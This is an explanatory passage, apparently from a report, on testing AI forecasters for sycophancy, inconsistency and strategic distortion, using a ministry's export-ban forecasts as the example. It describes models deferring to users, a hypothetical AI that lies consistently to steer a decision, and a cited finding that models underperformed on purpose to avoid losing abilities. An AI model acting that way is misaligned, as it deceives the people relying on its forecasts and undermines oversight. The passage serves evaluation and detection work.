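Suppose the ministry's AI forecasts a 60% chance that the ban will end, and is then told that the neighbour has scheduled trade talks. It estimates that such talks are 80% likely if the ban will end and 40% likely if it won't, so its forecast should rise to 75%. Suppose it answers 75% when the prompt contains no opinion, 80% when the prompt includes a third party's opinion that the ban will end, and 90% when the prompt attributes that opinion to the user. These forecasts correspond to odds of 3 to 1, 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. The third party's opinion multiplies the odds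 by 1.33, and attributing it to the user multiplies them by a further 2.25.

Atwell and colleagues applied this method to forecasts of how conversations such as negotiations would end, and to judgements about morality and cultural norms. The table shows the average shifts in log odds, then how the extra shift for the user would change a forecast of 50%.

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Extra shift when the user holds it | 50% becomes |
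|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 51.9% |
| Phi-4 | 0.183 | 0.201 | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 76.2% |

The third-party condition matters most for GPT-4o mini. Adding the user's opinion produced a shift of about 0.4, but four fifths of that shift also appeared when somebody else held the opinion. Without the third-party condition, the whole shift would have looked like sycophancy.

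The comparison is imperfect because the third party was a random first name with no stated expertise. A trade official who uses the ministry's AI deserves more attention than a stranger, so the AI could reasonably shift somewhat further toward the official's opinion. The Bayesian check has a similar limit, since it covers the evidence but gives the opinion no value. Any response to the opinion therefore counts as a departure from the right answer.

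It also shows why sycophancy can't be detected from accuracy alone. The user's agreement moved a model further from the Bayesian answer when the model had already overreacted to the evidence, but usually brought it closer when the model had underreacted. For GPT-4o mini, these effects nearly cancelled, and the average error ended up slightly lower than before.

Training can reduce the user's influence without making the model independent of opinions in its prompt. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent forecasts, using the same target whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The extra shift when an opinion came from the user rather than a third party fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the shift for a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657. Measuring only the extra shift would therefore have missed most of the remaining deference.

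### Sycophancy in current models

All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a preferred answer over five messages. Another model judged whether the AI gave in, flattered the user or otherwise went beyond the evidence.

| Model | Conversations with a sycophantic failure | After an instruction to put accuracy first |
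|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% |

Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate without the instruction, 26.2%. Pulipaka and colleagues chose scenarios that were hard to pass, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The instruction also made the models colder towards users, which matters less to a ministry that wants a probability. In 94% of the failures, the problem appeared after the AI's first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed most of them.

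The evidence is mixed on whether sycophancy declines as models improve. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compared 17 models and found that the more capable ones reversed their stance less often, with rates ranging from 5.3% of topics for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B. But *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) found almost no difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which scored 1.43 and 1.42 on a five-point scale, and worse results for the generation between them. These studies score what a model writes in a conversation. A model that holds its position in an argument could still move its probability by ten points, so the ministry needs to test forecasts directly.

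### A test for copying and sycophancy

The ministry can combine these methods into one procedure.

1. Ask the AI for a forecast in a new session that contains nobody else's opinion, and block forecasting and betting sites from its searches. This is the blind forecast.
2. Ask again in separate sessions in which the user claims to believe different probabilities, such as 20% and 80%, without giving reasons.
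3. Repeat step 2, but attribute each belief to another person with the same job and experience as the user.
4. Measure how far the forecast moves when the stated belief changes.
5. When the questions resolve, regress the outcomes on the blind forecasts and on what the users really believed.

For step 4, a convenient measure is the change in the AI's log odds divided by the change in the log odds of the stated belief:

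$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(a_{80})-\operatorname{logit}(a_{20})}{\operatorname{logit}(0.8)-\operatorname{logit}(0.2)},\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here a₈₀ and a₂₀ are the AI's forecasts after it reads a stated belief of 80% and 20%, respectively. An AI that ignores the belief has λ = 0, and one that repeats it has λ = 1. Suppose the ministry gets these answers about the export ban.

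| Who holds the belief | AI's forecast if the belief is 20% | AI's forecast if the belief is 80% | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another official | 94% | 96% | 0.15 |
| The user | 90% | 97% | 0.46 |

The AI gives the same opinion three times as much influence when the user holds it. Since the two people are equally qualified, at least one of these responses is wrong, but we can't tell which from the shifts. The regression in step 5 is meant to identify it. If officials' real opinions have a coefficient of 0.15, the AI responds correctly to the other official and is sycophantic towards the user. If the coefficient is 0.46, the AI responds correctly to the user's opinion and gives too little weight to everyone else's.

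Steps 1 to 4 need no outcomes, so the ministry can complete them in a day. It should use many questions, because forecasts also vary between runs. In the system that Alur and colleagues tested, a typical run was about 7 points from the average of many runs, so the difference between two single runs has a typical error of about 10 points. Averaging the difference over 100 questions reduces that error to about 1 point.

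The test should match how the officials use the AI. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four models in their chat apps and through the interfaces that software developers use. A result from one type of access may not apply to the other. If officials argue with the AI for half an hour before accepting its forecast, some test sessions should also include repeated pressure. The invented beliefs should be kept out of any forecast that the ministry will use.

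The same design can test whether the AI copies the market, with a market price replacing the user's belief. Dominus could show only that forecasts resembled prices, because nobody had varied the prices at random. If the ministry shows the AI an altered price in some sessions and the forecast follows it, the price caused the change. The ministry can also check whether the AI's forecast adds any information to the real price when the AI hasn't seen that price.

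### When the AI should defer

A λ close to 1 is sometimes correct. Suppose the AI's typical error is 10 points, a busy market's is 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The earlier formula for weights then gives the AI's blind forecast 8% of the weight and the market price 92%. If the blind forecast is 95% and the price is 60%, the best combined forecast is 62.8%. An AI that answers 62.8% has used the price correctly, even though it may seem to be copying the market.

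For a user with no other source, 62.8% is the right answer. If the ministry is going to do its own pooling of the AI and the market, it needs the AI's blind forecast of 95%. The 62.8% already incorporates the market price of 60%, so averaging the two counts the market twice. The average is 61.4%, which cuts the weight on the blind forecast from 8% to 4%.

Some systems, such as the one in *Forecasting Future Language*, deliberately ask the model to revise the market price. The model starts from the price and updates on company documents, and the result is then mixed with the price. The model's contribution is the size of its revision. If the price is 60% and the AI raises it to 70% after reading a new report, it has multiplied the odds by 1.56. A ministry that trusts this reading of the report should use 70%. Averaging 70% with the price as if they were two independent opinions would give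 65%, which is right only if the AI tends to overreact to what it reads.

The size of a change in the AI's forecast doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "regressive" sycophancy, where a user's objection moves a model from a right answer to a wrong one, from "progressive" sycophancy, where it moves the model from wrong to right. For probabilities, the ministry can compare the AI's Brier scores before and after it hears the officials' real opinions. If the later forecasts are better, the officials knew something useful, although the AI may still have moved too far.

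How much the AI should defer also depends on where the opinion came from. A minister who has just spoken to the neighbour's trade minister may have information that no search could find. But if the minister is sure the ban will end because the AI said so last week, the opinion adds no information, and an AI that raises its forecast in response is counting its own earlier forecast as new evidence. The official who enters the question should therefore record what each opinion is based on and leave out any that came from the AI.

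## Tests for inconsistent and strategic forecasts

Suppose the AI gives a 95% chance that the export ban will end by 30 June and a 90% chance that it will end by 31 July. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong, because a ban that has ended by 30 June has also ended by 31 July. An official can see this without knowing anything about grain. Fluri and colleagues use such contradictions to test AI systems that are better than their judges, who may be unable to tell whether any single answer is right. The judge picks questions whose true answers must obey some rule, asks the AI all of them and checks whether its answers obey the rule.

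Consistency tests can find errors even in systems far above human level. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on positions where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In one case, doing so changed the engine's estimate of the chance of winning by 69%. Only 0.09% of 200,000 positions produced a difference of more than 0.5 on the engine's scale from −1 to 1. At that rate, a ministry that ran 500 random checks would have a 64% chance of finding no errors of that size. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so the ministry should look for questions on which its AI is likely to be inconsistent.

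### The checks, and a bet the AI must lose

Write F(A) for the AI's probability of event A. The last column of the table gives forecasts that break each rule.

| Check | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(A)+F(\text{not }A)=1$ | 95% that the ban ends, 10% that it stays |
| Paraphrase | $F(A)=F(A')$ if A and A′ mean the same | 95% for "by 30 June", 88% for "before 1 July" |
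| Conjunction | $\max(F(A)+F(B)-1,\,0)\le F(A\text{ and }B)\le\min(F(A),F(B))$ | 60% for trade talks, 95% for the ban ending, 50% for both |
| Conditional probability | $F(A)\,F(B\mid A)=F(A\text{ and }B)$ | 60% for talks, 90% for the ban ending if there are talks, 40% for both |
| Deadlines | $F(\text{by }t_1)\le F(\text{by }t_2)$ if $t_1$ is earlier | 95% by 30 June, 90% by 31 July |
| Expected evidence | $F(B)=F(B\mid A)F(A)+F(B\mid\text{not }A)(1-F(A))$ | See below |

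Researchers often measure an inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose the AI will buy or sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, at a price in dollars equal to its stated probability. If its forecasts are inconsistent, the trader can choose a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance of trade talks, a 90% chance that the ban will end if there are talks, and a 40% chance that it will end if there are none. Together these imply a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% chance that the ban will end, but the AI's forecast is 95%. The table shows the trader's profit in cents. In a conditional bet, both sides get their money back if the condition isn't met.

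| Outcome | Sell "ban ends" at 95 | Buy "ends if talks" at 90 | Buy "ends if no talks" at 40 | Buy half of "talks" at 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks, ban ends | −5 | +10 | 0 | +20 | 25 |
| Talks, ban stays | +95 | −90 | 0 | +20 | 25 |
| No talks, ban ends | −5 | 0 | +60 | −30 | 25 |
| No talks, ban stays | +95 | 0 | −40 | −30 | 25 |

The trader always makes 25 cents, the gap between 95% and 70%. The bet doesn't show which of the four forecasts is wrong, but it gives the ministry a good reason to ask before it cancels the grain order.

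### How closely consistency tracks accuracy

A consistency check is most useful if inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using ten checks on models from that year.

1. They collected 242 resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold and had language models write 1,000 more from news articles.
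2. GPT-4o combined these into sets with a known logical relation, such as two questions and a third asking whether both events will happen. It also scored how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid asking about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest.
3. Another model call rejected sets in which the logical relation didn't hold.
4. Each forecaster answered every question separately.

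They scored violations in two ways. The arbitrage measure is the profit a trader can guarantee when prices move as the trader bets, which keeps the profit finite. For a forecast of p for an event and q for its opposite, it is

$$V=-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

The frequentist measure asks whether the gap could be noise. It imagines a forecaster who estimates each probability by simulating the world a limited number of times, and divides the gap by the noise this would cause:

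$$v=\frac{|p+q-1|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)+q(1-q)+0.001}}.$$

| Event | Opposite | Arbitrage measure | Frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.003 | 0.071 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.009 | 0.134 |

Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the first measure reaches 0.01 or the second exceeds 0.129. On both measures, a 5-point gap near certainty counts almost as much as a 10-point gap in the middle of the probability range.

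The next table shows how each check's arbitrage measure correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence (includes deadlines) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
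| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional probability check did well on both sets of questions, while the negation check was informative on one and misleading on the other. But there were at most 14 forecasters, several of which used the same underlying model. With 14 forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.87. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did.

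### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistent forecasts are worse, correcting the inconsistency might improve them. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer related questions, then replaced its forecasts with the consistent ones a trader would have bet on. When one question paraphrases another, this means averaging the log odds of the two answers. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds of correction.

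| Adjusted for | Violations of that check | Violations of the conditional check | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 87% | 0.173 |

Each adjustment reduced violations of the check it targeted, but violations of the conditional check hardly fell. Adjusting for negation made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy. The gain from paraphrases may just be the usual benefit of averaging several answers.

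Fluri and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large negation errors fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%, but large paraphrase errors rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A ministry should therefore give an AI little credit for passing a check that its developer trained it to pass. The ministry can keep some checks secret and choose the related questions itself.

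### Newer models

Newer models still make inconsistent forecasts, though the size of the inconsistency varies widely. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to forecast the next day's return for various stocks. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked 14 questions about them, each in a separate session. They measured inconsistency as the largest profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. This equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts consistent, if the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single forecast.

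By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts needed an average adjustment of 0.2 percentage points, and Mistral Small 3.2's needed 20. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave a very similar order to ranking them by adjustment size, with a correlation of 0.91. The stock prices may have been in some models' training data, which would affect their Brier scores.

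GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and much less consistent when the user added a gut feeling of "around 70%". Randomness explains little of its inconsistency, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same with questions based on ForecastBench. In separate chats, the share of forecasts open to a Dutch book exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, it fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. A single chat is therefore a poor test of consistency, because an AI that has just given 95% for the ban ending can simply subtract to get 5% for the ban staying. The ministry should test its AI in separate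 sessions, but ask related questions together for forecasts it plans to use.

Combining consistent forecasts can also create an inconsistency. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the panel and the AI each gave probabilities that added up to 100%. If the ministry applies the logarithmic pool to each outcome as a separate yes/no question, it gets 40.8% for a full lifting, 23.8% for wheat only and 13.1% for no change, which add up to 78%. Kotawala (2026) studies this problem in systems that combine several model calls and finds that retrieving more information, telling the model about the full set of outcomes and having another model combine the answers each either failed to fix it or made it worse. Dividing the ministry's three numbers by their sum would at least make them add up to 100%.

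These checks need no outcomes, so they also work on questions that resolve late or never. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 sets of questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of daily stock returns were three to four times as inconsistent for days two, five and ten years ahead as for the next day.

### The martingale test

A forecaster's successive forecasts of one event should also fit together. If the AI expects its forecast to be 80% tomorrow, it already has reason to forecast 80% today. A rational forecaster's next revision should therefore be unpredictable from its current forecast b:

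$$E[b_{t+1}\mid b_t]=b_t.$$

A sequence with this property is a martingale. Suppose the AI's forecast is 70%, and it will learn tomorrow whether there will be trade talks. There is a 60% chance of talks, which would raise the forecast to 90%, and a 40% chance of no talks, which would lower it to 40%. The weighted average is 70%, so the AI can expect a large revision without knowing its direction.

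A trader can exploit a forecaster whose current forecast differs from the one it expects to give later. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives the trader's maximum guaranteed profit, as a share of initial wealth, as D/(1 + D), where D is the distance between the current forecast and the expected later one. If an AI forecasts 70% now and expects to forecast 80% later, D is 0.1 and the maximum guaranteed profit would be 9.1%.

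He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test the rule with a regression across many questions:

$$b_{t+1}-b_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 b_t+\text{error}.$$

For a rational forecaster, β₁ is zero. A positive value means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative value means that forecasts tend to move back towards the middle, as they would if the forecaster had overreacted.

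They applied this test to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, as the models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, moral debates and reviews of scientific papers. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasting, so a forecast of 90% rose by about 3 points more than a forecast of 10%. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of 18 slopes were negative and none was statistically significant. Combinations with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores.

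The result is suggestive, but another model had to infer the probabilities from the text. A forecasting model that worded its early reasoning cautiously and its conclusion firmly would show the same pattern, even if its estimate never changed. Many of these forecasters were also barely better than guessing, so the link with accuracy may not hold for today's systems.

Later work applies the idea in other settings. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examine models that read their own earlier output. On average, that output shouldn't shift a model's predictions, because it contains no new evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests AI agents that revise their beliefs as they run experiments.

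That work also addresses a bias caused by random noise in the forecasts. If today's forecast is too high by chance, tomorrow's will probably be lower, so the slope of revisions on today's forecasts is negative even for a rational forecaster. Suppose single runs vary by 7 points around the AI's usual answer and forecasts on different questions vary by 30. Noise alone then gives a slope of about −0.05, enough to hide the entrenchment that He and colleagues found. Predicting the revision from an earlier forecast avoids this bias because the earlier forecast's noise is unrelated to today's. The ministry could also average several runs each time to reduce the noise.

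A second version of the test compares how far forecasts move with how much uncertainty disappears. For a rational forecaster, these are equal on average:

$$E\Big[\sum_t(b_{t+1}-b_t)^2\Big]=E\big[b_0(1-b_0)-b_T(1-b_T)\big].$$

Suppose the AI's forecasts go from 70% to 90%, 60% and 95% before the ban ends. The squared movements, including the last step to 100%, add up to 0.255, while the uncertainty removed is 0.21. A gap on one question could be chance, but if movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty over many questions, the AI is overreacting to news or its forecasts are noisy.

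The ministry must keep resolved questions in the data. The forecast probability that the ban will end by 30 June can fall steadily for weeks while nothing happens, as long as jumps to 100% on some questions balance such declines across the whole set. If officials drop each question once the event happens, the data will omit those jumps, and even a perfect forecaster's revisions will look predictable.

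### Coherent forecasts that are still wrong

A forecaster can pass these checks without knowing much. One that always gives the historical frequency, such as 40% for any export ban, will be consistent if all its frequencies come from the same records. One that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, but fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%. It also passes the martingale test, since it never revises its forecasts, unless the ministry counts the outcome as the last revision. The test then checks calibration, but the ministry can't run it until the outcome is known.

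A forecaster can also report false probabilities that are consistent with each other. Suppose the AI's real forecast is 70%, but it reports 95% to get the ministry to cancel the grain order. The table shows two ways it could do this.

| Event | Real forecast | Lie on the main question | Lie on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks take place | 60% | 60% | 74.3% |
| Ban ends if there are talks | 90% | 90% | 98.7% |
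| Ban ends if there are no talks | 40% | 40% | 84.4% |
| Ban ends | 70% | 95% | 95% |

The first lie fails the expected evidence check and leads to the sure-loss bet above. The second lie passes every consistency check because an honest AI would report exactly the same numbers after seeing evidence that is 8.1 times as likely if the ban will end as if it will stay.

The checks make lying harder because the AI has to distort every related forecast by the right amount in sessions that share no memory. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might expose dishonest models, assuming that telling the truth makes consistency easier. But an AI that derives all its answers from one distorted estimate would need no extra effort to stay consistent.

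Honest forecasts can also fail the paraphrase check. In the earlier example of a bank run, forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be right if the newspaper published them, because each correctly allows for its own effect. An AI that gave 10% in one session and 90% in another would fail the check. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle such cases, so the ministry should specify who will see the forecast.

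### Forecasts in which the AI has a stake

Since a coherent lie passes the checks, the ministry has to look for distortion where the AI or its developer has something to gain. It could ask whether a regulator will fine the AI's developer this year, and match this with a question about a similar company in which the developer has no interest. Let y be 1 if the outcome is good for the company and p the AI's probability of that outcome. The bias is

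$$\text{bias}=\text{average}(p-y)_{\text{stake}}-\text{average}(p-y)_{\text{no stake}}.$$

A positive result means that the AI is too optimistic about its developer compared with similar companies. If the Brier score is about 0.15, the test needs about 940 independent questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 5 percentage points, and about 235 for a bias of 10 points. Few developers have that many fines, lawsuits and product launches in a year. A bias wouldn't prove intent, because it could come from the developer's own publicity in the training data.

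Varying the stated purpose is faster because, like the test that varies the user's stated belief, it needs no outcomes. The ministry asks the same question about grain in many separate sessions and randomly varies what it tells the AI about how it will use the forecast. It might describe a routine exercise in some sessions and a decision about whether to renew the developer's contract in others. Every stated purpose should involve keeping the forecast private, since people who act on a forecast may change the event it predicts.

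A model's performance can change when it reads about how its answers will be used. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found in 2024 that some models deliberately did worse on arithmetic problems after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic abilities. These problems have known answers, so the result doesn't show that a model would also distort its probabilities.

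Andrews and Sarkar's experiment is closer to forecasting, but the stake belonged to the user. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became less consistent when the user mentioned having about 10% of their savings in the company. Mentioning coffee also made them less consistent, so the cause may have been the addition of an irrelevant sentence rather than the money. Andrews and Sarkar measured consistency, not whether the forecasts became more favourable to the company. Neither experiment tested forecasts in which the model or its developer had a stake.

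Reading the AI's explanation can't replace these tests. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's written reasoning can leave out the evidence that changed its forecast, and that its internal activations are a more reliable guide. A ministry that buys forecasts through a website can't inspect those activations, but it can compare the answers the AI gives for different purposes. If they differ, resolved questions can show which purpose produces the more accurate forecasts.

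## Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

Consistency checks can show that a forecaster is wrong somewhere, but they can't rank two consistent forecasters. Suppose the ministry cancelled its grain order last year and now asks whether the cancellation raised the price of bread. No outcome will settle the question, so the ministry can only compare each answer with other answers.

The simplest rule is to pay people for giving the same answer. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such methods and shows a flaw in this one. If two people earn money for labelling a picture identically, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

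### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a better rule, called peer prediction. Its example is about product reviews, but the numbers also fit the question about bread.

Before looking at any evidence, every analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that cancelling the order raised the price and a 50% chance that it had no effect. Each analyst then consults her own sources. She finds reassuring evidence 85% of the time if cancelling had no effect and 45% of the time if it raised the price. An analyst who finds worrying evidence should be 79% sure that the price rose. But she should also think there is a 54% chance that the next analyst found reassuring evidence, so a rule that pays her for matching the next analyst's report would reward her for hiding what she found.

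Under peer prediction, the ministry asks each analyst which evidence she found. It uses her report to calculate the probability of each possible report from another analyst, called the reference analyst. It then uses a proper scoring rule to score those probabilities against the reference analyst's actual report. If the analyst truthfully reports worrying evidence, the ministry calculates a 54% chance that the reference analyst will report reassuring evidence, and her expected logarithmic penalty is 0.69. If she falsely reports reassuring evidence, the ministry calculates a 71% chance instead, and her expected penalty rises to 0.76.

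Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no analyst can gain by lying while the others are honest. The argument requires that different evidence leads to different expectations about the reference. The ministry must also know the prior probabilities and how often each kind of evidence turns up, which are hard to know for a question that has never had an outcome.

There are other equilibria, and some give analysts lower penalties than honesty does. If all the analysts always report reassuring evidence, each has a penalty of 0.34, compared with an average of 0.63 when everyone is honest. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple version of the game over many rounds. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The game made coordination easy and honesty took no effort,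 so a flat fee might do worse when forecasters have to spend days on research.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the ministry to know the prior. Each analyst gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. If she chooses answer k, her score is

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

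Here $\bar x_j$ is the share of analysts who gave answer j, $y_j$ is the scored analyst's prediction of that share, and $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The sum rewards accurate predictions of how the others answered.

That term makes it worthwhile to report a minority opinion. An analyst with worrying evidence expects 46% of the others to have worrying evidence too, while analysts with reassuring evidence expect only 29% to have it. She therefore expects worrying reports to be more common than the group predicts. In a very large panel where everyone else reports honestly, her expected first term is 0.15 if she reports worrying evidence and −0.19 if she reports reassuring evidence.

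The method needs many respondents who share a prior, and they must choose from a fixed set of answers instead of giving a probability. They can still coordinate on false answers. According to Lehmann, most experiments on the method have a further weakness, which is that they told people honesty would maximise their reward without explaining the scoring formula. In one, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, 47% after being told that honesty would maximise their reward, and 44% when the money was real. This shows that the assurance makes people more honest, but it is little evidence about whether the formula does. The formula could matter more for an AI trained on it, since a training reward affects a model whether or not anyone explains it.

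### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median forecast, is much easier to explain. Karger and colleagues argue that if everyone expects the other group to work carefully, the best way to predict its median is to work carefully too.

They acknowledge that laziness can also be an equilibrium. In their example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing only her own answer. If everybody knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it reaches the same answer, only the 500 million equilibrium remains.

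Their formal model of honest reporting also assumes that forecasters have no shared starting estimate. If they do share one, they have a reason to report something other than what they believe. The analyst with worrying evidence believes there is a 79% chance that the price rose, but she expects an honest colleague's forecast to average 55%. If her penalty is the squared distance from that forecast, she should report 55%. If she is scored against the median of a large team whose members work separately, her best report rises to 69%. It reaches 79% only if the team pools its evidence so well that its median is almost certain to be close to the truth.

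Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast quantities such as temperatures, share prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of the month. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

| How the prize was decided | Error of the middle estimate | Error of the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
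| By reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| By the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as outcome scoring on people's middle estimates (p = 0.40) and somewhat worse on their full range of estimates (p = 0.03). But the participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters, who were competing to predict the outcomes most accurately. Lehmann points out that this differs from having two similar groups predict each other. The participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth.

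In another study, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 11 policies and two policy combinations would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the scoring rewarded agreement and no outcome could show whether the estimates were right.

For the ministry, the method works only as well as the reference group.

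### Why a better-informed forecaster can stand in for the truth

Srinivasan and colleagues address this by choosing a reference who knows more than the person being scored. In their self-resolving market, forecasters arrive one at a time, read all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$ receives

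$$r\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}.$$

Suppose the market gives a 60% chance that cancelling the order raised the price of bread, and the AI moves it to 80%. If the last forecast is 90%, the AI earns 0.9 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.19. If the last forecast is 50%, the AI loses 0.20.

The AI doesn't know what the last forecast, r, will be, but it can work out the average if the last forecaster will know everything the AI knows and more. The martingale rule then applies to the two of them as it does to one forecaster over time, so an AI that believes 80% should expect the last forecast to average 80%. Because the payment is linear in r, only that average matters, and the AI's expected payment is 0.092, the same as if the payment were based on the true answer. Reporting 90% instead would lower the expected payment to 0.047.

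This method is vulnerable because the last forecaster has read the AI's report and may believe a lie. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 50%, and the first forecaster's evidence can lead her to believe either 49% or 99%. The next forecaster has almost no other evidence. If she believes 49% and reports it, her penalty is about 0.69. If she reports 99% instead, he believes her and repeats it, which reduces her penalty to about 0.06.

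The remedy is to have enough forecasters with new evidence follow that their evidence outweighs the lie. The last few forecasters are paid a flat fee because too few people follow them. For analysts like those in the bread example, the paper's formula guarantees that if about 50 others follow, a report can't move the expected final forecast more than one percentage point away from the forecaster's true belief. Fewer may be enough, but the ministry has only ten panel members. If it wanted an average of 20 scored forecasters in addition to the 50 paid flat fees, each forecaster would have only about a 49% chance of being scored.

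The payment also discourages laziness, because a forecaster who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing. But the payment doesn't prevent every kind of collusion. If the ministry scores each forecast against the forecast a fixed, even number of places later, instead of against the last forecast, forecasters can alternate between 0% and 100%. Each forecaster then changes the previous forecast enormously and matches her reference exactly, so the payments have no limit.

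Even when the AI is the best forecaster in this market, the last forecaster can be a suitable reference for scoring it. He doesn't have to be more skilled than the AI, but he has to use its report well and add evidence of his own. People often fail at this, as the experiments on human-AI teams showed. If an AI estimates 95% but predicts that people will finish at about 80% whatever it reports, its best report is 80%. The theory also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior and that their evidence is independent given the true answer. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market on real forecasters.

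### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. In each round, one model's answer is the source and another model's answer is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it. The source's score is

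$$\ln P(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\ln P(\text{target's answer}).$$

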